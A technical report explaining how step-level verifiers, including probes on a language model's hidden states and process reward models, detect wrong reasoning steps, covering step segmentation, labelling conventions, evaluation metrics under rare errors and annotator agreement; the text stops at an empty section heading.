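# Detecting wrong reasoning steps from a language model's internal computation

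## Reasoning traces, verifiers and what can be read inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Current models usually write out intermediate reasoning before answering a hard problem. This text, called the reasoning trace, gives a checker more to examine than the answer alone. A step-level verifier is a program that goes through a trace step by step and scores how likely each step is to be wrong. A step may be a line, a sentence or a longer block. Most of these verifiers use the text. The best known are process reward models, which are separate models trained to score written steps. Newer verifiers, called internal verifiers, instead use the numbers that the model computed while writing the step. The main question is whether internal verifiers can detect errors that a careful reading of the output would miss.

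### How a model writes a trace

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. Then the calculation runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write as

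P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where tᵢ is the i-th token and the bar means "given". Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Confidence*, apply the same rule to steps: each step depends on the problem and on all earlier steps, and the answer depends on the problem and the whole trace. A slip in step 3 thus becomes part of the input for step 4 and for everything after it. The model may notice the slip later and start again, but the faulty step stays in the trace.

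### Right answers with wrong steps behind them

The simplest way to check a reasoning trace is to compare its final answer with the known one, but flawed reasoning can also reach the correct answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, and a model that finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 still answers correctly if the question asks only for |x|. In the cases that the paper calls miracle steps, the correct result appears without a derivation. The researchers then made the same model answer without any reasoning. The correct answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% of the problems where other kinds of flawed reasoning had reached the correct answer, which suggests that the model had partly memorised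 the answers.

How often a solution with the right answer contains a wrong step depends on the problems. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of solutions with step labels, the share of correct-answer solutions with a wrong step rose from 3.5% on the easy word problems of GSM8K to 51.8% on the much harder Omni-MATH. Stronger models still make these errors. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Of these, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of the 154 contained a false step.

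Most of those 24 errors did not affect the final answer. Eight were in an exploratory branch or were corrected later, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips too small to change the answer. The other two solutions reached the right answer only by luck. One of them was for a question about whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a mute is placed on the bridge. The model argued about the amplitude instead, but both go down. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of how the parts of a trace depend on one another, also found that most errors play no part in deriving the final answer.

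Such errors therefore matter little to someone who wants only the answer, but they do matter to someone who needs the derivation itself or wants to train a model on its steps. They also make final answers a poor test of a step-level verifier, because a verifier that correctly flags one of them will seem to have raised a false alarm.

### What exists inside the model as it writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two contributions to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified,

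hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attentionₗ + feedforwardₗ

The vector hₗ is the hidden state of that token at layer l. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small Meta model used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Its hidden states therefore contain about 131,000 numbers for one token and about four million for a step of 30 tokens.

The attention contribution brings in information from earlier tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads. For the token at position i, a head computes a weight for every position up to and including i, and these attention weights add up to one. The head then sums the transformed vectors at those positions, each multiplied by its weight. For example, when a model multiplies 41 by −1, a head may put a large weight on the "41" in the previous line and so draw heavily on that position. But as Ferrando and colleagues point out, the weight doesn't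 account for the size of the vector it multiplies, so a large weight on a tiny vector contributes very little. The feed-forward contribution comes from a block, also called an MLP, that uses only the token's own vector. The block responds to patterns in that vector and adds new content based on them.

After the last layer, k, the model rescales the hidden state, multiplies it by a matrix U to get one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

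p(next token) = softmax(U · norm(hₖ))

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, but the text keeps only the token that the software picked. A number that the model wrote with probability 0.99 therefore looks the same as one it wrote with probability 0.40. The text also leaves out the millions of intermediate values that the model computed to produce each token.

### Probes

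A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those numbers while the model's own weights stay fixed. The standard choice is logistic regression on a single hidden state, which Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write as

p(error | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector h is the hidden state, rescaled so that each dimension has mean zero and unit variance across the training examples. The vector w holds one weight per dimension, and b is a single number. The product w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, and σ converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe has 4,097 numbers to learn.

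Training needs examples with a label y, 1 for wrong and 0 for right. The procedure looks for the w and b that minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

plus a penalty on large weights. Yuan and colleagues label a whole trace by whether its final answer is wrong; a step-level probe has the same equation, with one label per step. Somebody must also choose which layer to use, usually by trying several on held-out data, and which token's state should stand for the step. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, average over all the tokens of the step for their baseline probe, while *HSRM* (2026) describes a verifier that takes the states at the boundaries between steps.

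Researchers keep probes this simple because a large classifier could learn to solve the task itself, and its success would then show little about what the hidden state contains. Even a linear probe can memorise its training set when it has thousands of weights. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, saw this happen with 15,090 training examples and largely fixed it by cutting the free parameters to 513. Leakage between training and test data can also make a probe look better than it is. States from one trace closely resemble each other, so the experiments in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keep all the states from a question in either the training set or the test set. Even with these precautions, a probe's success shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for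 Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes.

### Three kinds of access

Verifiers differ in how much access to the model they need. Some need only its output, which includes the text, the final answer, any confidence the model states, and the token probabilities. Others need the raw hidden states and attention weights, without interpreting what individual numbers represent. The most demanding need an interpretable reconstruction of the computation. To build one, researchers replace parts of the model with sparser substitutes called transcoders, then trace which parts influenced the output in an attribution graph.

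Zhao and colleagues call these black-box, gray-box and white-box methods and put the final logits under black-box. Other papers use the labels differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts even sampling probabilities as gray-box, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) likewise groups log-probabilities with neuron activations. In work on AI audits, white-box means full access to weights, activations and gradients.

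This report counts token probabilities as output because the model is built to produce them. Ni and colleagues describe their verifier as working from internal states, but its input for each token consists of attention weights to the one to three preceding tokens and the logits of the most likely candidates. The logits count as output here, so if such a verifier beats one that reads text, the improvement may come from the probabilities rather than from anything deeper in the model.

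### The writer's states and a reader's states

Any transformer that processes a reasoning trace computes hidden states for it, even if another model wrote the trace. A process reward model, for example, computes them when it scores a step. "Hidden states" can therefore mean the states of the model that wrote the step or those of another model that processes it afterwards.

Rathmayr and colleagues detect claims that the source documents do not support by probing the hidden states of an "observer" model, which reads the finished response and generates nothing. One probe works for responses from six different models, and it would also work for a commercial model whose internals are not public. The probe did better than asking the observer for a verdict, with all four observers they tried. The method is still an output-based check, because it takes only text from the model being checked. The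 term internal verifier covers only methods that use the hidden states of the model being checked.

Anyone with the weights of the model that wrote a text can run the text through it again and recompute its internal states, apart from rounding differences. These states may reflect the model's own way of processing the text, which another model need not share. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether this gives an advantage. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's states or those of a different model given the same question. Over all questions, the two sets of states worked about equally well, perhaps because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same ones. On the questions where the models differed, a model's own states gave better predictions for factual recall but not for mathematics.

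That result raises doubts about internal verifiers, which researchers have tested largely on mathematics. It is not decisive, because the probes used only the question, before the model had written any steps. Still, a fair test of an internal verifier should include both a probe on another model's states and a text-reading baseline.

### Measuring a verifier when errors are rare

Most steps in most traces are correct, and this makes verifiers easy to overrate. Take an invented set of 1,000 steps, 20 of them wrong, and a verifier that ranks all 1,000 from most to least suspect. A user picks a cut-off and flags everything above it. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the flags catch. The false positive rate is the share of correct steps that get a flag too. Precision is the share of flagged steps that really are wrong. Suppose that moving the cut-off down the ranking gives these results:

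| Steps flagged | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 59 | 10 | 49 | 50% | 5% | 17% |
| 113 | 15 | 98 | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| 215 | 19 | 196 | 95% | 20% | 9% |
| 510 | 20 | 490 | 100% | 50% | 4% |

Suppose also that the wrong steps in each row sit together in the ranking, just below the correct steps counted in that row.

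AUROC is the probability that a random wrong step ranks above a random correct one. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent form that is easy to compute by hand, which is one minus the average share of correct steps that rank above a wrong step. Of the 20 wrong steps here, five have no correct steps above them, five have 5% of the correct steps above them, five have 10%, four have 20% and one has 50%. The average is 10.25%, so the AUROC is about 0.90, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

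In the table, the false positive rate at 95% recall is 20%, so catching 19 of the 20 errors means flagging 20% of the correct steps. That is 196 false alarms, about ten for each error caught.

PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, shows this. One common way to compute it is to go down the ranking, record the precision at each wrong step, and average the 20 values, which gives about 0.33. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that chance level is the share of wrong steps, rather than 0.5, so a random ranking would score about 0.02. The verifier does far better than chance, but most of its alarms are still false.

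The verifier's precision is low because wrong steps are rare. If the same verifier scored 500 wrong and 500 correct steps, the cut-off with 95% recall would catch 475 errors and raise 100 false alarms. Its precision would be 83%, with the AUROC unchanged at 0.90.

Real results can closely resemble the invented ones. On arithmetic problems where 1.2% of steps were wrong, the graph-based verifier of Zhao and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.92, a PR-AUC of 0.29 and a false positive rate of 37% at 95% recall. About 12 in every 1,000 such steps are wrong, and catching 95% of those would mean also flagging about 366 correct steps.

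McDermott and colleagues show that PR-AUC is not in general a better measure than AUROC when errors are rare, contrary to the claim in many papers. Suppose a verifier ranks steps by how likely they are to be wrong and puts a correct step just above a wrong one. Swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it raises PR-AUC more near the top. PR-AUC therefore suits a reviewer who has time to check only a few alarms, and the false positive rate at 95% recall suits one who needs to catch nearly every error. PR-AUC values from different datasets should also be reported with their chance levels, which equal the share of wrong steps. That share runs from 0.2% to 6.6% in the three datasets of Zhao and colleagues, so a PR-AUC of 0.07 would be chance on one of them and about 35 times chance on another.

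## What counts as a step, and what makes a step wrong

To train or test a step-level verifier, researchers have to decide where each step of a trace ends and what makes a step wrong. They settle both questions in several ways, so two papers that report detecting wrong steps may have measured quite different things. An invented example shows how much the choices matter. Three boxes hold 12 pencils each, someone takes out 8 pencils, and the problem asks for half of what remains. The answer is 14. A model writes four lines:

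1. 3 × 12 = 36
2. 36 − 8 = 26
3. 26 / 2 = 13
4. Recheck: 36 − 8 = 28, so 14

Line 2 is false, line 3 follows from it, and line 4 goes back to line 1 and repairs the damage.

### Cutting a trace into steps

The simplest method is to have the model divide its own reasoning into steps. In *ReProbe*, a study of small verifiers trained on internal states, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026) told Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 to write each step on a single line and include its result. These instructions allow "Multiply 5 by 4, which equals 20" but not "Multiply 5 by 4", which would give a labeller little to check. The resulting steps are fairly even in length. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, the average answer length divided by the average number of steps is about 33 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 36 for Phi-4, although Phi-4 writes nearly twice as many steps.

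Some models have a thinking mode, in which they write long free-form reasoning before the answer. For this reasoning, whose layout a prompt cannot prescribe, Ni and colleagues treated every sentence as a step. Many of these sentences make no claim ("Let me look at that again"), and under the labelling instructions they count as correct. The same is true of phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step" under the instructions that Zhao and colleagues wrote for GSM8K. Counting such sentences as correct steps lowers the share of wrong steps, and therefore the chance level of PR-AUC.

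Blank lines are another natural boundary between steps, but models use them unevenly. *ProcessBench* found that some solutions had a blank line after every fragment, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. It removed all the line breaks and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert new ones. Qwen altered the wording of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and *ProcessBench* dropped those whose final answer had changed. This repair is reasonable for a verifier that reads text, but it is more awkward for an internal verifier because the repaired text no longer has exactly the tokens that the original model wrote, and running it through that model again gives somewhat different hidden states.

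Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used much longer steps in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They split traces at blank lines, then merged neighbouring blocks until every step had at least 400 tokens. This keeps the number of steps manageable in traces of up to 16,000 tokens. But the whole pencil trace would fit inside a step that long, and such a step can contain both an error and its correction.

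How a trace is divided into steps can, by itself, greatly change the share of steps that are wrong. The pencil trace has one wrong step in four if each line is a step, one in five if the word "Recheck" becomes its own step, and one in one if the whole trace is a single step.

It is also easy to match step boundaries to the wrong hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues meant to read each step's state at its last token, but their position calculation ignored the padding that makes traces in a batch equally long, so they read states up to 512 tokens too early. For the final step, the reading fell inside the step in only about 51% of traces. In the rest, the verifier received the state of an earlier step.

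### Four ways to label a step

**Local validity.** A step is locally valid if it follows correctly from the problem and the steps before it. *ProcessBench* annotators looked for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications, so a step can be wrong because of what it leaves out. In the pencil trace, only step 2 is invalid. Step 3 is valid because half of 26 is 13, and step 4 is valid because it uses the correct 36 from step 1.

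In practice, the labelling instructions determine what counts as a wrong step. Ni and colleagues used AI judges with two prompts. Under the prompt for single-line steps, the judge looks for errors that would keep the writer from the correct solution, and also for redundant reasoning. Under the prompt for sentences in thinking mode, redundancy is acceptable, and a step is wrong if it contains an explicit logical or computational error or contradicts an earlier step. A judge that followed the first prompt literally could pass step 2 of the pencil trace, since the trace still arrives at 14. A judge that followed the second literally would mark the recheck wrong, since 28 contradicts the earlier 26. A capable judge may label both sensibly anyway, but neither prompt's criterion is exactly local validity.

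**First error.** The first error is the earliest step that is not locally valid. With v for validity (1 or 0), it is

τ = min { t : vₜ = 0 }

Many datasets stop at the first error because later steps are hard to judge. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had to evaluate "not ((False or (True and False)) or (True or False))", which is False. In its second step, the model dropped a pair of parentheses, so "not" applied only to the first half. Its later steps, "not False = True" and "True or True = True", are logically sound, but they evaluate the wrong expression and lead to the wrong answer, True. The researchers kept each trace up to and including its first error and discarded the later steps.

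Their automatic check for arithmetic and Boolean problems shows another reason to do so. They asked the model to write out the simplified expression after each step, and a program compared its value with that of the original. In the pencil problem, the original expression is (3 × 12 − 8) / 2, which equals 14. After step 1 the expression is (36 − 8) / 2, which is still 14. After step 2 it is 26 / 2, or 13, so the program reports an error. The value is still 13 after step 3, so the program would fail that step too, although it is locally valid. Up to the first error, checking the value and checking local validity give the same labels, except when a faulty simplification happens to preserve the value.

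Other researchers keep the steps after the first error and count them all as wrong. Alvarez and Baheri (2026) do this in *Where Does Reasoning Break?* because they argue that these steps rest on a corrupted state, even if they look plausible. By this rule, the recheck in the pencil trace is wrong, even though it reaches the correct answer.

The two conventions produce very different data. In a ten-step trace whose first error is step 4, discarding the later steps leaves one wrong step in four, while counting them as wrong gives seven in ten. Counting them makes late steps mostly wrong, so a verifier can score well partly by detecting a step's position in the trace. The hidden states may also return to normal after an error. Alvarez and Baheri can give steps after the first error less weight, to keep such states from diluting their estimate of what an error looks like in the hidden states.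 Discarding the later steps, however, means the verifier is never trained or tested on steps that follow an error, though it will have to score them in use unless the user stops the model at the first alarm.

**Continuation value.** This label ignores the reasoning inside the step and measures the model's prospects after it. It is the probability that the model, continuing from that point, reaches a correct final answer:

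Vₜ = P(final answer correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

Researchers estimate it from rollouts. They take the trace up to step t, let the model continue it K times with random sampling, and record the share of continuations that succeed:

p̂ₜ = correct continuations / K

Subhnil and colleagues used between 4 and 16 rollouts per point. Their main scan tested the bare problem, steps 1 and 2, and then every second step, with 8 rollouts each. A 20-step trace therefore needs 96 rollouts across 12 points. The method takes a lot of compute but needs no human labellers. Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model, was trained on labels of this kind.

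Labels based on so few rollouts are noisy. If the true chance of success is 20%, eight independent rollouts all fail about 17% of the time, making the step look hopeless when it is not. Subhnil and colleagues labelled some traces in two separate rounds. In the round with fewer rollouts, the model's estimated chance of success collapsed partway through 815 of these traces. The round with more rollouts gave a different result for 84 of the 815, mostly because the estimate was near zero from the start.

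Even a perfectly estimated continuation value depends on the model as much as on the step. A false subtraction barely lowers the value if the model always rechecks its arithmetic, and a correct first step has a value near zero if the model can't solve the problem. A continuation that reaches the right answer through an invalid argument also counts as a success, so the miracle steps described earlier raise the value.

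The unrecoverable step is defined from these values. It is the first step of a failed trace at which the value is at or below 0.1 and stays there at every later point:

min { t : Vᵤ ≤ 0.1 for every u ≥ t }

A model may make a mistake early and still have a fair chance of correcting it for many steps, so the step where it loses that chance need not be the first error.

**Outcome label.** The last method checks the final answer and labels every step correct or wrong to match. It needs only an answer key, which is why Subhnil and colleagues could train a probe on 144,000 traces for each of two models. In the pencil trace, this method labels all four steps correct, including the false subtraction. If the model had stopped at 13, the method would have labeled all three steps wrong, including 3 × 12 = 36.

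The table sets the labels side by side. The rollout results are invented.

| Step | Local validity | First error, later steps discarded | First error, later steps wrong | Successful rollouts | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3 × 12 = 36 | correct | correct | correct | 8 of 8 | correct |
| 2. 36 − 8 = 26 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 of 8 | correct |
| 3. 26 / 2 = 13 | correct | no label | wrong | 2 of 8 | correct |
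| 4. Recheck: 28, so 14 | correct | no label | wrong | 8 of 8 | correct |

Only step 1 gets the same verdict under every label. A verifier that flags only step 2 is perfect under the first two labels. It misses two of three errors if later steps also count as wrong, and one of two if a step counts as bad when fewer than half of its rollouts succeed. Under the outcome label, it catches no errors and its one flag is a false alarm.

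### How far labellers agree

Finding the exact step where a solution goes wrong is hard even for experts. *ProcessBench* had three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics check each solution. They hesitated so much over unfamiliar problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions. If the three disagreed, the team added a fourth annotator and then a fifth, and discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions this way. Among the rest, the first three annotators had all agreed on 80.1% to 95.9% of the error-free solutions, depending on the source of the problems, but on only 47.8% to 66.7% of the solutions with an error. Counting the discarded solutions would lower these figures.

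Annotators for *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, had the same task and agreed more often. All three agreed on 72.0% to 92.1% of solutions, depending on the subject. These figures cover both sound and faulty solutions, though, and agreement on faulty ones alone may be lower, as it was in *ProcessBench*.

Agreement on single steps looks higher, but much of it comes from the fact that most steps are correct. Four of the authors in the Meta study of computational graphs, by Zhao and colleagues, labelled about 700 steps from 100 Boolean and arithmetic problems, with at least two people on each step. They agreed on 87.3% of steps. The AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with the human consensus on 84.1%. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for the agreement that chance would produce:

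κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.42 between humans and 0.26 between humans and the judge. These numbers imply that chance agreement was about 78% in both comparisons. Agreement between humans was therefore 42% of the way from chance to perfect, and agreement between humans and the judge was 26% of the way. The paper notes that kappa can understate agreement when one label is rare, as it was here even after the authors added extra wrong steps to the sample.

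Most of the disputes concerned steps after a first error, and the final dataset leaves those steps out. Its labels are therefore probably better than you would expect from the two kappas, though Zhao and colleagues give no agreement figure for the remaining steps alone. For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, they also kept only the steps on which the judge and the automatic check agreed. This made wrong steps even rarer, because the unclear cases it removed were more often errors. The GSM8K labels come from the judge, with no automatic check but a manual review of part of the data.

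The judge in the *ReProbe* study, the open-weight reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, did better. Its labels matched human labels on 95.29% of 17,067 steps from PRM800K, a set of model-written mathematics solutions that people had labelled step by step. The judge had the reference answer, which a verifier in use does not have. For six other datasets, Ni and colleagues labelled 101 to 313 steps per dataset themselves, and agreement ranged from 87.05% to 99.28%.

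These percentages also need a baseline, such as the agreement a judge would get by calling every step correct. On trip planning, agreement was 93.06%, and the judge labelled fewer than half of Qwen3-8B's steps correct, so it was clearly telling good steps from bad. Agreement was lowest, at 87.05%, on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate proofs. There the judge labelled 81.9% of Qwen3-8B's steps correct, so calling every step correct might have done nearly as well. The sentence labels for thinking mode came from another judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which was not included in the comparison with humans.

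When errors are rare, even a good labeller can distort the evaluation of a verifier. In the arithmetic data of Zhao and colleagues, only about 12 steps in 1,000 are wrong. A labeller that marked just 1% of the correct steps as wrong would add about 10 false errors to the 12 real ones. A perfect verifier would then seem to miss nearly half of the labelled errors.

Outcome labels are more reliable, but they have faults too. The grader that Subhnil and colleagues used marked some correct answers as wrong because the model had written "true" where the key had "yes". The grader also could not parse the answers in nearly 3,000 failed traces for each model. Correcting the yes-or-no labels changed the reported results by less than two percentage points.

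### Why the labels must belong to the model's own traces

A process reward model can learn from labelled text from any source. An internal verifier also needs the computation that produced each step, so Zhao and colleagues ruled out PRM800K and similar datasets and labelled new traces generated by Llama 3.1 8B, the model they were studying.

One could run PRM800K solutions through Llama and record its hidden states, but Llama would then be reading another model's solutions, not writing its own. The difference matters most for errors. If Llama reads "36 − 8 = 26" in another model's solution, its computation just before the last number may strongly favour 28, so the 26 that follows doesn't match its prediction. A probe could learn to detect that mismatch. When Llama makes the error itself, it has given 26 enough probability for the software to pick it, and there may be no mismatch to detect.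 A probe trained on other models' mistakes could therefore do well on its training data but miss Llama's own mistakes, which it is meant to catch. *ProcessBench* has the same limitation, since its solutions come from twelve models, each of which wrote only a fraction of them.

The problems in such datasets remain useful. Ni and colleagues took 10,800 problems from PRM800K, had the model under study write three new solutions to each, and had an AI judge label the steps. Each new model needs its own solutions and labels, because a probe trained on one model's states does not work on another's. AI judges and outcome labels are so common in this field mainly because few groups can pay experts to label thousands of new traces for each model. Continuation values depend on the model in two ways, since it generates both the trace and the rollouts.

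### What a probe learns from outcome labels

Subhnil and colleagues prove that a probe trained on outcome labels learns the expected outcome of the trace, given the hidden states. The probe gives every step a score, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the step is wrong.

The argument is short. Let Y be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and let g be the probe's output for some pattern of hidden states h. Training minimises the loss given earlier for probes, summed over all steps. Suppose that a fraction q of the training steps with states h come from successful traces. Their average loss is

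L(g) = −q log g − (1 − q) log(1 − g)

Setting the derivative to zero gives g = q, so the output with the lowest average loss is the success rate among steps with those states, whether or not the steps themselves are valid. For example, if 80 of 100 such steps come from traces that succeeded, an output of 0.8 gives an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for an output of 0.5 and 0.64 for an output of 0.95.

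This connects the outcome label to the continuation value. At a given point in a trace, the expected outcome is the continuation value by definition. The hidden states are computed from the text so far, so the ideal probe averages that value over all the traces that would produce the same states:

g*(h) = E[Y | h] = E[Vₜ | h]

The output equals Vₜ only if the states the probe reads keep all the information in the text that bears on the outcome. Subhnil and colleagues did not test this condition, and a probe that reads one token at two layers may well miss some of that information.

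Suppose the model in the pencil trace corrects its subtraction error nine times out of ten. The ideal probe then gives step 2 a score of about 0.9, although the step is false. On problems that are too hard for the model, the ideal probe would give the first step a very low score even if nothing was wrong with it. In more than half of the failed traces that Subhnil and colleagues labelled, the estimated chance of success was at or below 0.1 before the first step.

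A probe trained on outcome labels can still learn something about errors, because an error usually lowers the chance of a correct answer. It learns less when the model often recovers from errors, or when success depends more on the difficulty of the problem than on errors in the steps. The proof assumes unlimited data and a probe that can represent any function of the states. A real probe only approximates the expected outcome, and a logistic regression may do so poorly. More data or a larger probe would improve the approximation, but the probe would still be estimating the expected outcome rather than whether the step is valid.

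## Process reward models and other verifiers that read the text

A process reward model is a retrained language model that needs only the text of a solution, so it can check solutions from many models. As with a probe, the meaning of its scores depends on the labels it was trained on. A verifier that reads a model's internal computation requires more access, so it is worth using only if it improves on process reward models or on the newer verifiers that write out a critique.

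### How a process reward model scores a trace

A process reward model takes as input the problem followed by the solution, with a marker at the end of each step. In *OpenR* (2024), an open-source toolkit for these models, the marker is a run of line breaks. The model learns to predict a plus sign after the marker if the step is correct and a minus sign if it is wrong, and the probability of the plus sign can serve as the step's score. Other designs add a small classifier that outputs the score directly. Either way, the model reads the solution once and scores each step from the problem and the solution up to that step's marker.

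Training adjusts the weights of the language model that reads the text. It minimises the loss given earlier for probes, summed over the steps of the trace, except that a label of 1 now marks a correct step. A wrong step adds 1.61 to the loss if its score is 0.8, but only 0.22 if its score is 0.2.

The most common use is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions and the verifier picks one. This requires a single score for each trace. Suppose a model writes three solutions to the pencil problem, whose answer is 14. The scores are invented. Candidate C is the trace from the previous section in which the model makes a subtraction error and then corrects it.

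| Candidate | Step scores | Answer | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 for each of six steps | 13 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.95, 0.80, 0.95 | 14 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.98, 0.30, 0.60, 0.97 | 14 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.97 |

Ranking the candidates by their minimum step score selects A, ranking by the product of the step scores selects B, and ranking by the last step's score selects C. Another option is to add up the scores of all candidates that share an answer. With the minimum as the trace score, the answer 14 totals 1.10 and beats 13, which totals 0.90, although the highest-scoring single candidate answered 13.

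The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole trace is correct. But many developers train the model to predict whether all the steps so far are correct. The last score is then the probability that the whole trace is correct, and multiplying the scores counts the chance of an early error several times.

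*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) scored each solution by its lowest step score. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych), a method for labelling steps automatically, used the last step's score because earlier experiments had found that it selected better solutions. If the labels come from rollouts, however, the last step's label records only whether the answer is correct, because there is nothing left to continue after it. The step's score then predicts whether the answer is correct, and an earlier wrong step need not lower it.

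### From human labels to automatic ones

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind were the first to thoroughly compare step labels with outcome labels. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and that step and all later ones counted as wrong. This gave 9,856 step labels.

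The researchers then had reward models choose among 96 solutions per problem. The model trained on step labels chose a wrong answer for 14.1% of problems, and the one trained on outcome labels for 14.8%. Among the chosen solutions with correct answers, 3.5% and 4.4% respectively contained a wrong step. Majority voting did much worse, with 22.3% wrong answers and a wrong step in 11.4% of the solutions with correct answers. The human ratings were noisy, though. The 3.5% is the midpoint of a range from 0.5%, if both raters had to find a mistake, to 6.5%, if only one did.

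The best system in the study cut the share of correct answers reached through wrong reasoning from 14.0% in earlier work to 3.4%, using a reward model trained on outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues found that the predictions of such models agreed better with human step labels than with the outcome labels they were trained on. These results seem to make step labels unnecessary, but Uesato and colleagues warned that the agreement might be specific to GSM8K. On easy problems a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so the two kinds of label mostly agree. They differ more often on harder problems, such as those in Omni-MATH, where *ProcessBench* found a wrong step in about half of the solutions with correct answers.

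In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to the harder MATH problems. Models trained on step labels clearly outperformed those trained on outcome labels, and the system trained on step labels solved 78% of a representative set of test problems. Many later verifiers were trained on PRM800K. Its annotators stopped at the first error in each solution, so it contains almost no information about how a trace continues after an error.

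Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* used rollouts to label steps automatically. A 7-billion-parameter model continued each partial solution eight times, and the last step of the partial solution counted as good if at least one continuation reached the right answer. This produced labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. When a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 256 solutions to each MATH problem, a verifier trained on these labels chose a correct one 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.4% for majority voting. Combining the two methods gave 48.1%. The verifier also did better than one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its having four times as much training data and to training on solutions like those it had to judge.

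They also checked their labels by hand on 160 GSM8K steps. With a 70-billion-parameter model and four continuations per step, 86% of the labels were right. Accuracy fell with more continuations because a step is labeled good if any continuation succeeds, so each added continuation gives a false step another chance to be labeled good. If the model recovers from a false step one time in five, that step has a 59% chance of being labeled good with four continuations and an 83% chance with eight.

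In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team showed that a verifier trained on rollout-based labels can be poor at finding errors. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 445,000 Math-Shepherd samples scored 28.9 out of 100 on ProcessBench, according to Qwen results reproduced in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). For its own verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the team used both rollouts and an AI judge, and kept only the labels on which the two agreed.

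Researchers have since tried other ways to label steps cheaply:

- Rizvi and colleagues give a model the reference solution and have it match each step to the relevant part of that solution before grading it. This takes less than half as many tokens as rollouts guided by tree search. The benefit for choosing answers was small: on MATH, with majority voting added, their verifier reached 24.1%, against 23.8% for one trained on outcomes.
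- *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic checks to build chains of reasoning with a deliberate error, so that the position of the first error is known in advance.
- *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) takes its labels from inside a teacher model. The teacher is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks, and the confidence of that routing becomes the target score for the step. The finished verifier reads only text, so its users need no access to anyone's internal states.

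### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

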